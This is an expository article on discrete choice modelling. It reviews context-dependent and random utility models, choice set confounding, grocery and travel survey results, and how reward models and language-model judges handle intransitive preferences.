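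The first two lines can then be combined into one, because only differences in utility within a menu affect choices. Raising B's own value by 1 has the same effect on choices as lowering every other option's utility by 1 whenever B is on the menu. Seshadri and colleagues therefore define c(A, B) as b(A, B) − a(B), and A's utility becomes the sum of c(A, B) over every other option B on the menu.

The model fits the red and blue buses if each bus lowers the other's utility by 0.69 and every other c is zero. The shares are then 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus. The model can also violate regularity, because c is positive when a decoy raises its target's utility.

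| Model | Parameters for n options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| MNL | n − 1 | 9 |
| Context-dependent model | n(n − 1) − 1 | 89 |
| The same, with effects of pairs | – | 404 |
| Separate choice rates for every menu | (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 | 4,097 |

For 100 options, the context-dependent model needs 9,899 parameters, which is too many for most surveys. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number by giving each option two short lists of r numbers, one for how strongly it influences others and one for how it responds to them. To get c(A, B), they multiply each of B's influence numbers by A's matching response number and add up the results. For example, with r = 1, if a bus has an influence of −0.5 and a train has a response of 2, the bus lowers the train's utility by 1. This low-rank version has 2nr parameters for n options, so 100 options with r = 2 need 400.

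*Modeling Choice via Self-Attention* (2023) proves that a closely related low-rank model is equivalent to a neural network with a single self-attention head, a component that language models use to relate each word to the others.

### Why one menu size is not enough

Suppose a canteen always offers three dishes, chosen from a longer list. Curry could be popular because its own value is 1 higher than any other dish's. Or all the dishes could have the same value, and each other dish on the menu could add 0.5 to curry's utility. Either way, whenever curry is offered, its utility is 1 higher than the other dishes', and 58 percent of diners choose it.

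The two explanations give different predictions only when the menu changes size. Against a single rival, curry keeps its advantage of 1 under the first explanation and gets 73 percent of the orders. Under the second, its advantage falls to 0.5 and it gets 62 percent. The low-rank versions have the same problem. Seshadri and colleagues prove that data on all the menus of two different sizes are enough to identify the parameters, as long as at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the size of the full list.

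### Results for San Francisco

Seshadri and colleagues rejected IIA with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷. They then held out 20 percent of the trips and predicted them from the rest. At every value of r they tried, the context-dependent model did better than MNL and mixtures of MNLs. The version without the low-rank restriction also beat both, but it did not beat the low-rank versions.

The improvement is highly significant but small. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, fitted both models to all the trips and compared their log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the sum, over all trips, of the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the traveler's actual choice. The context-dependent model's log-likelihood was higher by 85 for commuting and 96 for shopping, or 0.017 and 0.030 per trip. This means it typically gave the actual choice a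 probability 1.7 percent higher for commuting and 3.1 percent higher for shopping. If MNL put a commuter's chance of driving at 44 percent, the richer model might put it at just under 45. Even these gains are probably overstated, because the researchers measured them on the same trips they used to fit the models.

In *DeepHalo*, a more recent paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested MNL and a pairwise context model on held-out trips from the same surveys. The pairwise model's advantage was 0.13 per trip for commuting and 0.16 for shopping, five to eight times the figures above. But MNL has a single best fit to any data set, so two teams fitting it to the same surveys should get nearly the same result. The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues did not fit their MNL fully, which would make the context model look better than it is.

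Zhang and colleagues also fitted a neural network that allows effects of pairs and larger groups of options. It improved on the pairwise model by 0.010 per trip for commuting and 0.042 for shopping, although the held-out samples had only about 500 and 300 trips. On the shopping data, a version limited to single options and pairs fitted almost exactly as well as one with no limit, so the terms for larger groups seem to add very little.

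### Odd one out

The model's advantage is much clearer when people have to compare the options with one another. Seshadri and colleagues used data from a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. IIA fails by design, because whether a photograph is the odd one out depends on the other two. A beach is the odd one out when shown with two mountains, but not when shown with a mountain and another beach.

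The data contain 3,355 choices among 120 photographs. An unrestricted context-dependent model has 14,279 parameters, more than four for every choice, whereas a low-rank version with r = 2 has 480. Because all the menus have three options, the parameters are not identified, so the researchers added a penalty that favors small values. The low-rank models predicted held-out choices much better than MNL and mixtures did, and the unrestricted model's performance was in between. The fitted parameters were also plausible, since adding a photograph usually made similar ones less likely to be picked.

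This is good evidence that the model can detect a strong context effect in a few thousand choices. We can learn little about preferences from it, because the instructions were to judge each photograph against the others.

### Effects of features

The context-dependent model has a separate number for each pair of options, so it cannot predict the effect of an option that nobody has seen. Tomlinson and Benson avoid this by letting the features of the menu change how much weight people put on each feature. In their model, the weight on feature p in menu M is

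θ(p) + the sum, over all features q, of A(p, q) × the average of q in M.

If A(price, stars) is positive, people mind high prices less when the hotels on offer have more stars. With d features, the model has d² + d parameters. For five features, that is 30 parameters, compared with 5 for MNL.

Tomlinson and Benson applied it to seven general data sets, two of which describe the same choices with different features, and to 13 social network data sets. In the network data, a person chooses which of a contact's own contacts to get in touch with. The feature model fitted significantly better than MNL (p < 0.001) in four of the seven general data sets and all 13 networks.

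To measure prediction, they ranked the options in each held-out menu from most to least likely and recorded the position of the chosen option, from 0 for first to 1 for last. The feature model predicted significantly better than MNL in two of the seven general data sets and nine of the 13 networks. The table gives the average position for some of these, where a lower number means better prediction.

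| Data | MNL | Feature context model | Mixture of MNLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings on Expedia | 0.386 | 0.380 | 0.320 |
| Hypothetical cars | 0.294 | 0.266 | 0.293 |
| Sushi | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.272 |
| Facebook wall posts | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.217 |
| Trust ratings among Bitcoin traders | 0.189 | 0.144 | 0.173 |

The Bitcoin result, a 24 percent reduction, is the largest. The hotel result is also highly statistically significant because there are more than 276,000 bookings, but the context model moves the chosen hotel up by only about a fifth of a place in a list of 38. A model that mixes people with different tastes improved the ranking about 11 times as much. However, when Tomlinson and Benson compared log-likelihoods on the full data, the context model gained about four times as much as the mixture, so it is unclear whether context or differing tastes matters more for hotels.

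The sushi data come closest to an experiment. Each of 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from 100, and Tomlinson and Benson treated the top-ranked kind as the person's choice. People who saw more oily sushi showed a stronger dislike of oiliness (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶). Since the menus were random, this effect must come from the menu and not from who saw it. But accounting for it did not help to predict held-out choices. The effect could also arise without individual tastes changing, since people who love oily sushi divide their choices among more options when there is a lot of it. When Tomlinson and Benson allowed for a mixture of tastes, adding context effects no longer improved the fit significantly.

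The results for cars have a different problem. People appeared to like trucks more when the menu contained more trucks, and the same was true of vans and station wagons. This puzzled Tomlinson and Benson, so they looked up how the survey worked. Its researchers had asked each household what it planned to buy next and then offered it similar vehicles, so people who wanted a truck saw more trucks.

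### Choice set confounding

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson call this problem choice set confounding. People with different tastes face different menus, as when the food delivery app showed an extra sushi restaurant mainly to sushi lovers.

In their example, people choose a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who choose a dog 25 percent of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75 percent of the time. Some also have the option of a fish, which nobody wants. For 1,600 people, the numbers might be:

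| | Cat or dog | Cat, dog or fish |
|---|---|---|
| Cat people | 300 | 100 |
| Dog people | 300 | 900 |
| Share choosing a dog | 50% | 70% |

Dogs are chosen more often from menus that include the fish because people who prefer dogs tend to see those menus. This looks like a violation of regularity, but the fish doesn't make dogs more popular.

The San Francisco surveys have the same weakness. Koppelman and Bhat worked out each person's menu from their circumstances. They counted walking as an option if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the person had a license and the household had a car. These circumstances also affect how people like to travel.

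Among commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take transit, 72 percent drove alone. Among those who could also cycle, 83 percent drove alone. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it would violate regularity if the two groups had the same tastes. But the people who could cycle probably differed in some other way, such as living closer to work, since the option of cycling is unlikely to make people want to drive.

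Tomlinson and colleagues tested this by adding travelers' traits to the models. The table shows the gains in log-likelihood.

| What they added | Commuting | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, to MNL | 883 | 343 |
| Context effects, to MNL | 85 | 96 |
| Context effects, to MNL with traits | 20 (p = 0.08) | 29 (p = 0.36) |

Traits improved the fit about ten times as much as context effects did for commuting, and almost four times as much for shopping. With traits in the model, context effects were no longer significant. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that confounding more likely explains the IIA violations in these surveys.

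San Francisco's travelers may still have been subject to context effects. Their menus follow from traits such as distance and car ownership, so people with the same traits mostly face the same menu. Once a model includes those traits, little variation in menus is left to reveal a real effect, so the surveys can't easily separate the influence of the menu from that of the traits.

Differences in taste also account for most of the gain in a larger survey. Zhang and colleagues compared several models on 81,086 trips from the London Travel Demand Survey, using features such as cost, travel time and age. Their context model beat MNL by 0.22 per held-out trip, and a flexible random utility model, in which an option's utility doesn't depend on the other options, beat it by 0.18. The remaining 0.04 may reflect context effects, or just a better neural network.

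### Correcting for confounding

If researchers know what determined which menu each person saw, they can correct the pet data by weighting. Cat people had a three-in-four chance of seeing the short menu, so each one who saw it counts as 4/3 of a person. Dog people had a one-in-four chance, so each one who saw it counts as four. The short-menu group then represents 400 cat people and 1,200 dog people, of whom 62.5 percent choose a dog. Weighting the long-menu group the same way also gives 62.5 percent, so the apparent effect of the fish disappears.

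Weighting requires that every kind of person has some chance of seeing every menu. In San Francisco, people without a license never had driving on their menu, so they are missing from the data on menus that include driving, and weighting can't correct for that.

A second correction is to put people's traits into the utility formula, as in the table above. This works if the traits capture all the relevant differences in taste, which age and income are unlikely to do. Weighting needs only the traits that determined the menu, so it suits a website better, because a website can choose what to show based only on what it knows about the visitor. Researchers can also combine the two methods and get the right answer if either one's assumptions hold, but the estimates become noisier.

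Tomlinson and colleagues tried both corrections on the Expedia bookings. Adding details of each search, such as the number of children and the length of stay, barely reduced the log-likelihood gain from context effects, from 2,345 to 2,294. But those details are weak indicators of taste in hotels. Weighting made people look much less sensitive to price, probably because Expedia already shows them hotels that suit them, so they pick the cheapest. It also shrank, but did not remove, the context effects that involve price. So some of the context effects in hotel choice may be real, but part of the uncorrected estimates came from confounding.

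When a data set doesn't record people's traits, the menu can be a clue to their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped visitors to an online shop by the products they had looked at and fitted a separate logit to each group. These models fitted the purchases much better than a mixture with the same number of groups.

They also show that the context-dependent model does something similar. If a researcher fits a logit with traits, and the only traits in the data are facts such as "had a bicycle on the menu," the resulting formula is almost exactly the context-dependent model. The same parameters can therefore describe either how having a bicycle on the menu changes people's preferences or what kind of people have one available.

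If next year's commuters get their menus in the same way as this year's, the model will predict their choices equally well under either interpretation. Held-out trips come from the same survey, so predicting them well can't show which interpretation is right. But the interpretation matters to a planner who wants to know what would happen if everyone could cycle. If the 11-point gap between the two groups of commuters were a true context effect, making cycling available to more people would put more cars on the road.

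Tomlinson and colleagues showed the danger with simulated choices. As they matched menus more closely to tastes, the uncorrected models got better at predicting held-out choices from the same source but worse at predicting choices from random menus. Weighting improved MNL's predictions for random menus.

### Measuring violations in judgments of similarity

Random menus avoid confounding, and *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* used them to estimate how large IIA violations are. Participants saw a picture of a target food and chose which of three or four others was most similar to it. In one survey, the researchers designed 20 pairs of questions to provoke violations. In the other, a computer picked the foods for 500 questions at random, and each question received about 30 answers.

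In one of the designed pairs, both menus offered a kiwi, a raspberry and a third fruit. People were more likely to choose the kiwi when the third fruit was a strawberry, and the raspberry when it was a pear.

The model gives each food a similarity score, as MNL would, and adds a random shift that differs from menu to menu. If IIA holds, the shifts should be close to zero. Their estimated standard deviation was 0.29 in the designed survey and about 0.21 in the random one, compared with 0.05 in simulated data that satisfied IIA. In both surveys, the shifts were about 14 percent as large as the differences between the foods' scores.

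A shift of 0.21 is large enough to matter. It implies that when two foods appear together in two menus, the odds of choosing one over the other differ by a factor of more than 1.3 about half the time. Because each question has only 30 answers, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.5.

The evidence that these shifts reflect context effects, and not a mixture of people who choose differently, is weaker than the estimates. The researchers calculated how improbable each participant's answers were and compared the most unusual participant with the least unusual. The gap was significant (p = 0.03), but not after they removed one outlier (p = 0.27), and they concluded that the participants were fairly similar. This test can detect a few unusual participants, but it could easily miss two large groups. If half the participants matched foods by color and half by ingredients, everyone's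 answers would be about equally unusual. Adding a strawberry would then take votes from the raspberry in one group without changing the other group's choices, much as the blue bus takes riders from the red one.

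## Shop sales: how far any stable ranking can fit

A context model may beat the multinomial logit only because the logit is too rigid, in which case a more flexible random utility model might do just as well. In *The Limit of Rationality in Choice Modeling*, Jagabathula and Rusmevichientong (2019) propose a way to check this without committing to a particular model. They find the distribution over rankings that comes closest to the observed shares on all the menus at once, and call the remaining error the limit of rationality. If the limit is near zero, some random utility model fits the data, but if it is large, none does, however many parameters it has.

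They measure the error as the average, over all purchases, of

ln(observed share / fitted share).

An error of 0.01 means that the fitted shares give a typical purchase a probability about 1 percent lower than the observed shares do.

Ten options can be ranked in millions of ways, so finding the best mixture of rankings can be slow. But shops seldom run out of many products at once, which makes the problem smaller. If no menu lacks more than two of the ten, every customer can get one of her top three choices, so the calculation only has to consider the 720 ways to fill those three places. Jagabathula and Rusmevichientong use the structure of the menus to make the calculation practical in many applications, although it remains intractable in the worst case.

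### Calculating the limit for two menus

In the rounded results of Tversky and Simonson's camera experiment, the middle camera gets about half of the choices on both menus. *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model* (Berbeglia, 2018) reports the exact shares, which rise from 50 to 57 percent and so violate regularity.

| | Cheap | Middle | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, observed | 50% | 50% | – |
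| Two cameras, best mixture of rankings | 46.5% | 53.5% | – |
| Three cameras, observed | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Three cameras, best mixture of rankings | 23.8% | 53.5% | 22.7% |

Since every mixture of rankings satisfies regularity, the closest one gives the middle camera the same share on both menus. If equal numbers of people saw each menu, the best value is halfway between 50 and 57 percent. The error for the pair is then

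0.5 × ln(0.5/0.465) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.535) = 0.0025.

The error for the three cameras is also 0.0025, so that is the limit on how closely any stable ranking can fit. This error could easily be due to chance, because with 100 people in each group, a rise of seven points would be only about one standard error.

A much stronger violation comes from an experiment by Dan Ariely, which Chen and Mišić (2019) reproduce in *Decision Forest*. When 100 MIT students chose between a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59 and a print and web subscription for $125, 32 took print and web. When print alone was also available for $125, nobody chose it, but 84 took print and web. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.147. The rise is about seven times as large as for the cameras, but the limit is 60 times as large, because this measure of error grows roughly with the square of the violation.

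### Which grocery categories a mixture can fit

Jagabathula and Rusmevichientong applied their method to grocery sales and found categories in which no random utility model would perform acceptably. Chen and Mišić prepared the same data in the same way and compared several models in 30 categories. The records cover the first two weeks of 2007 in stores across 47 American markets. Chen and Mišić treated everything from one vendor as one product, kept the nine bestselling products in each category and pooled the rest into a "no purchase" option. They assumed that a store offered a product in a given week if it sold at least one unit that week.

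Their own model, the decision forest, represents each type of customer as a series of yes-or-no questions about which products are on the shelf. One type buys Maxwell House coffee if Eight O'Clock is also on the shelf, and the store's own brand if it isn't. A forest can reproduce any pattern of choices, including violations of regularity.

The table gives errors on held-out sales, multiplied by 100. The ranking mixture's error is a reasonable guide to the limit itself, which Jagabathula and Rusmevichientong calculate on the sales used for fitting. The last column allows for chance, since even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss the held-out shares slightly. The expected error from chance is roughly the number of shares free to vary, at most nine per menu, divided by twice the number of held-out sales.

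| Category | MNL | Mixture of rankings | Decision forest | Rough ceiling on error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diapers | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Household cleaners | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Soup | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Coffee | 2.54 | 1.36 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Yogurt | 3.92 | 2.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Milk | 3.86 | 2.17 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Hotdogs | 4.13 | 3.19 | 1.72 | 2.2 |
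| Average of all 30 | 1.72 | 1.26 | 0.60 | – |

For diapers and household cleaners, chance could explain nearly all of the mixture's error, so a retailer has no reason to drop regularity. For diapers, the forest even does worse than MNL. For milk and yogurt, a mixture of rankings removes a little under half of MNL's error, but the remaining error is about 5 times the chance ceiling for milk and 11 times for yogurt. The remaining yogurt error is about as large as it would have been in the camera experiment if the middle camera's share had risen by 20 points. The error for hotdogs is larger still, but their sales are spread over 100 menus, so much of it may be noise.

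On average, switching from MNL to a mixture of rankings removes about a quarter of the error, and switching to a forest removes about two thirds. The smaller improvement can still be valuable. Berbeglia describes a study of vehicle sales by Vivek Farias and colleagues, in which a general mixture of rankings predicted about 20 percent more accurately than MNL and a mixed logit. The researchers estimated that the more accurate predictions could increase revenue by about 10 percent.

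Most of the menus in this test also appeared in the data used for fitting. When Chen and Mišić held out whole menus, the forest's average error was 1.32, compared with 1.80 for a mixture of MNLs, the best of the random utility models. The forest's error was about a quarter below the mixture's, compared with about half below it when most menus were familiar. On the new menus, the forest beat all the random utility models in 22 of the 30 categories. A pairwise context model, similar to the one Seshadri and colleagues proposed, had less than half of MNL's error on familiar menus, but on new ones its error averaged 3.65 against MNL's 2.09. This reversal was due entirely to diapers, where the pairwise model was fitted to only 18 menus and had an error of 59.

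### What the leftover error means

These menus were not assigned at random. In the forest's estimates, adding Seattle's Best to a store's coffees raises Starbucks's share by about 25 percent on average. Seattle's Best may act as a decoy, but the stores that stock it may also be in places where people already like Starbucks, which is the problem Wang describes. A high limit therefore rules out a single mixture of rankings shared by all the stores, but it does not show that any shopper is inconsistent.

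The size of the improvement also depends on what the retailer wants to predict. *The Use of Binary Choice Forests to Model and Estimate Discrete Choices* (2019) tests another flexible model, the binary choice forest, on the same source of sales data, but measures errors for individual purchases. In coffee, the error is 0.262 for the forest and 0.267 for MNL, a difference of 2 percent, and the gap is smaller in most of the other categories. Individual purchases are hard to predict even for someone who knows the true shares. Suppose a brand's true share is 30 percent. A model that estimates 35 percent has a purchase-level error less than 1 percent higher than a model with the correct share, but a manager who uses its forecast to order stock will buy a sixth too much.

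### Customers who take their second choice

When a mixture of rankings fails, many context models may fit worse than the mixture because they can't reproduce every random utility model. Berbeglia's generalized stochastic preference model avoids this problem by keeping the rankings and adding a position to each one. A customer with position 1 chooses the best available option, as in any random utility model, and a customer with position 2 chooses the second best. With four types of customer, the model reproduces the camera results exactly.

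| Share of customers | Ranking | Takes | From two cameras | From three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | cheap, expensive, middle | first | cheap | cheap |
| 29% | middle, expensive, cheap | first | middle | middle |
| 21% | expensive, middle, cheap | first | middle | expensive |
| 28% | expensive, middle, cheap | second | cheap | middle |

When the expensive camera is added, the middle one gains the 28 percent of people in the last row and loses the 21 percent above them, a net gain of seven points. People in the last row might be avoiding whichever camera is most expensive.

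In Berbeglia's version of the model, a longer menu never makes people more likely to leave without buying, but some experiments have found that too many options put people off buying. Jena, Lodi and Sole (2021), in *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors*, remove this restriction by letting customers rank "no purchase" along with the products.

Jena and colleagues also work out how to estimate the model from sales. Their algorithm starts with customers who have one favorite and are indifferent among all the other products. It then repeatedly adds types with slightly longer rankings, some of whom take their second or third choice, when these improve the fit. It gives priority to types with short rankings because long ones can imply effects that the data don't support. For example, if a customer takes the second item available from a ranking of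 five, there are ten pairs of products in which adding one can make her choose the other, but the data may support only one of those effects.

### The 12.5 percent improvement

Jena and colleagues tested the model on 29 of the grocery categories, holding out whole menus. They report that it improved predictive accuracy by 12.5 percent on average over the same algorithm restricted to customers who take their first choice. That baseline is a flexible random utility model, so it was probably harder to beat than MNL would have been.

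The richer model reduced the total error from 0.135 to 0.118. This total is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares, and half of it is the fraction of sales that a model assigns to the wrong product. The richer model therefore got 5.9 percent of sales wrong instead of 6.8 percent, an improvement of less than one sale in a hundred.

The results also varied widely by category. Compared with the better of two ranking models, the richer model's error was 48 percent lower for cigarettes, 41 percent lower for beer and 38 percent lower for cold cereal, but 16 percent higher for soup and 13 percent higher for frozen dinners. Against the baseline alone, the richer model did better in 22 categories, did worse in six and tied in paper towels. Beer, cigarettes and cereal account for almost half of the average gain. The improvement for milk, which no mixture of rankings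 fits well, was only 8 percent.

Much of the gain depends on the priority given to short rankings. Without that priority, allowing second and third choices reduced the error by 5.6 percent. Short rankings did not help the baseline, so Jena and colleagues did not favor the richer model by leaving them out of the baseline.

In simulations where every customer took her first choice, the richer model's error was about 9 percent higher than the baseline's. The limit of rationality is an imperfect guide to when the richer model will do worse. For these consistent customers, the limit averaged 0.004 but reached 0.033 in one data set, about as high as the mixture's error for hotdogs.

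A low limit can also mislead. When up to half of the simulated customers chose a lower-ranked option, the limit averaged 0.057 with ten types of customer but only 0.008 with a hundred, because their inconsistencies largely canceled out. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives an example of two very different populations that produce the same totals. In one, everybody chooses consistently, but only half the people value one good highly relative to another. In the other, everybody has moderate tastes, but half the people choose inconsistently. An economist judging whether a price change made people better off could reach different conclusions for the two populations, and could not tell from the sales figures which conclusion was right.

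### Pooled products

The "no purchase" option in the grocery data includes all the smaller vendors' products, which vary from store to store. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026) show in *Random Utility with Aggregation* that this kind of pooling can make consistent shoppers look inconsistent. In their breakfast example, a researcher records a few brands of cereal and puts everything else under "other."

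Suppose two towns have the same mix of tastes. In each, 40 percent of people like Corn Flakes best, 30 percent like omelettes best and Corn Flakes second, and 30 percent like pancakes best. In the first town, Corn Flakes are the only cereal on sale and get 40 percent of choices. The second town has run out of eggs, so the omelette lovers eat Corn Flakes too, and the share is 70 percent. If shops in the second town also stock Crispix, which nobody buys, a researcher who groups omelettes and pancakes together will see what looks like a decoy effect, with Crispix appearing to raise the share of Corn Flakes. Recording omelettes and pancakes separately would show that the lack of omelettes caused the rise.

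Liao and colleagues prove that if the contents of the pooled option "other" are unknown and can change with the menu, consistent shoppers have to satisfy only two conditions. Choices from menus without "other" must fit a mixture of rankings, and adding "other" to such a menu must not raise any brand's share. Every menu in the grocery data includes "other", so neither condition can be checked directly.

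Some sales patterns would still be evidence against fixed rankings. A shopper with a fixed ranking who chose another named brand over Corn Flakes won't switch to Corn Flakes when the menu grows, as long as the chosen brand is still on sale. But a shopper who chose "other" might. So a brand's share has to rise by more than the share "other" had on the smaller menu before that comparison alone rules out fixed rankings.

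Pooling does no harm if the contents of "other" are the same for every menu, or if each shopper ranks all the pooled items next to one another. The first condition probably fails for groceries, since a store that lacks some of the nine big vendors is likely to be small and carry fewer minor vendors too. Liao and colleagues simulated shoppers who followed a logit over the individual items and then fitted a logit to the pooled data. The estimates became more biased as the contents of "other" varied more between menus. In some cases, the fitted model ranked two brands in the wrong order.

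### Mixed logits that are too rigid

A random utility model can also fit badly because the researcher has given it too few features. The mixed logit can approximate any random utility model under general conditions, but *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2026) shows that for a fixed set of products it needs enough features to do so. The number generally has to be at least one less than the number of products, and many applied studies use fewer.

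Suppose three DVDs cost $10, $20 and $30, and price is the only feature in the model. People who dislike paying rank the $10 disc first, and people who take price as a sign of quality rank the $30 disc first. Apart from random errors, nobody ranks the $20 disc first. The researcher can add a constant that makes the $20 disc more attractive to everyone, but then nobody will rank it last. No version of the model can describe a town where half the people rank the $20 disc first and half rank it last.

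Chang and colleagues measured the problem with four DVDs from a real sales data set, described by price per disc and number of helpful reviews. A mixed logit that was linear in these two features could not reproduce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Without product constants, it could predict at most 11 percent of all customers switching from the second DVD to the fourth when the second was withdrawn, even if many more would. Adding the squares of the two features and their product eliminated the error while keeping the model a random utility model.

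They illustrate the cost with a store that sells three products with these features and has to drop one. The fourth option is now buying nothing, and the third product is the most profitable, followed by the first.

| Share of customers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3, nothing, 1, 2 |
| 25% | 1, 3, 2, nothing |
| 25% | 2, nothing, 3, 1 |

If the store drops product 1, everyone who bought it moves to product 3, but if the store drops product 2, everyone who bought it leaves. The linear model allows at most 14 percent of all customers to move from product 1 to product 3, and at most 11 percent to leave when the store drops product 2, so the manager may drop product 2 and lose a quarter of the store's sales. Chang and colleagues invented these customers, so the example shows what the model can get wrong but not how often.

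The mixtures in the grocery study describe each brand separately instead of through a few features, so the grocery results avoid this weakness. On familiar menus, the mixture of MNLs had an average error of 1.25, about the same as the mixture of rankings at 1.26. But when a context model beats a mixed logit that has only a few features, the mixed logit may have lost only because it lacked squared terms.

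## Comparisons of AI-written text

Chatbot developers also depend on the simple model of preference. To improve a language model, they collect judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better, some from people and some from language models. Researchers have also begun to study the preferences that language models express when asked for their own. Evidence about one of these kinds of choice may not apply to the others. For example, a language model acting as a judge may choose in cycles even if people don't.

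### How a reward model learns

The usual method, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain, starts with a reward model. This is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

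Giving each answer one number assumes that a judge can compare any two answers and that her preferences are transitive. Bradley-Terry also requires the odds that she prefers A to C to equal the odds that she prefers A to B times the odds that she prefers B to C. A developer who uses r to pick the best of 50 candidate answers also assumes that the other 49 do not change how good an answer is.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when the verdicts break these rules, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice rates, giving more weight to pairs that judges compared more often. Suppose there are three answers, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If judges compared all three pairs equally often, the answers get equal rewards and the model predicts 50 percent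 for every pair. If judges never compared A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A will beat C 80 percent of the time, when the true rate is 33 percent.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from two independent sources. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write every winner and a weak one write every loser. The good fit then comes from how the developer made the data, so it isn't evidence about anyone's preferences.

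### Human judgments

Few studies have measured how often human judgments of AI-written text form cycles, either within one annotator or across annotators. To measure one annotator's rate, a researcher needs that annotator to compare all three pairs among three answers, preferably twice, to separate true cycles from slips. A data set with only two answers per prompt cannot contain a cycle.

Researchers who describe human preferences as cyclic often rely on evidence that doesn't come from comparisons of AI-written text. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tversky's disputed 1969 experiment with gambles.

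Even a very large set of preference judgments may be unable to reveal cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. More than 95 percent come from comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange, mostly written by people. The original compilers counted a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but scored higher. Each comment has one score, so these preferences are transitive by construction, whatever the voters thought.

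The collection is more useful for testing how well a single score per answer predicts human verdicts. Jahan and colleagues rated about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine qualities, such as coherence and completeness, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences. This model is essentially Bradley-Terry with nine features, so it cannot predict a cycle. It matched the human verdict on 68 percent of held-out pairs. GPT-4o, which read both answers together and could choose in cycles, matched it on 69 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

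People's preferences can conflict without producing cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. About 59 percent of choices came from a ranking that favors children and pregnant women, 26 percent from one that favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law, and 15 percent from a third. If 59 percent of people always followed the first ranking, the majority choice on every pair would match it, so majority choices could not form a cycle.

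### Majority cycles among many answers

When annotators have no dominant ranking, their majority preferences become very likely to contain a cycle as the number of answers grows. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give A a higher reward than B whenever a majority of annotators prefers A. If no pair is tied, some reward model can meet this condition exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. No reward model can meet it for Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose majority preferences among pizza, curry and sushi form a cycle.

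To calculate how often majority preferences contain a cycle, Liu and colleagues assume that each of three or more annotators has a strict ranking of all the answers, drawn independently at random. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow a version of Luce's model in which better answers tend to rank higher but no answer is overwhelmingly better than another. In both cases, the probability of no cycle falls exponentially as the number of answers grows.

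But the theorem requires only one cycle. If three annotators each rank three answers and all rankings are equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 percent, produce a cycle in the majority preference. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so we should expect about seven cycles, even though the majority preference is transitive in about 94 percent of triples.

The result for Luce's model also depends on asking only a few people. In that model, the share of the population that ranks A above B equals the Bradley-Terry probability. If a developer could ask everyone, the majority preferences would follow the model's scores and contain no cycles. The cycles come from sampling error in a small panel, so a reward model that removes them may describe the population better than the panel's majority votes do.

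In other populations, cycles remain however many people the developer asks. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6 percent of the resulting populations had a majority cycle. In such a population, a language model trained only to maximize reward would tend to settle on one answer, although most people prefer a different one. Liu and colleagues analyze an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward and searches for a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time on average. In a symmetric cycle of three answers, the resulting model gives each answer a third of the time.

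### Language models as judges

Language models are cheaper than human annotators and can easily judge every pair in a triple. Jahan and colleagues had three models compare long answers and found cycles in 4.7 to 15.3 percent of triples.

Noise alone could explain these rates. A judge who has one true ranking but errs in a fraction e of choices produces cycles in a fraction e(1 − e) of triples, which is 9 percent when e is 10 percent. But Jahan and colleagues set some triples aside as untestable. If a judge has compared A with B and B with C, and B won both times or lost both times, the third choice cannot create a cycle. If they left out every such triple, the same 10 percent error rate would produce cycles in 23 percent of the rest. The table shows the error rates that would produce the observed cycles under each assumption.

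| Judge | Cycle rate | Error rate needed, counting all triples | Error rate needed, leaving out untestable triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 14% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 19% | 6% |

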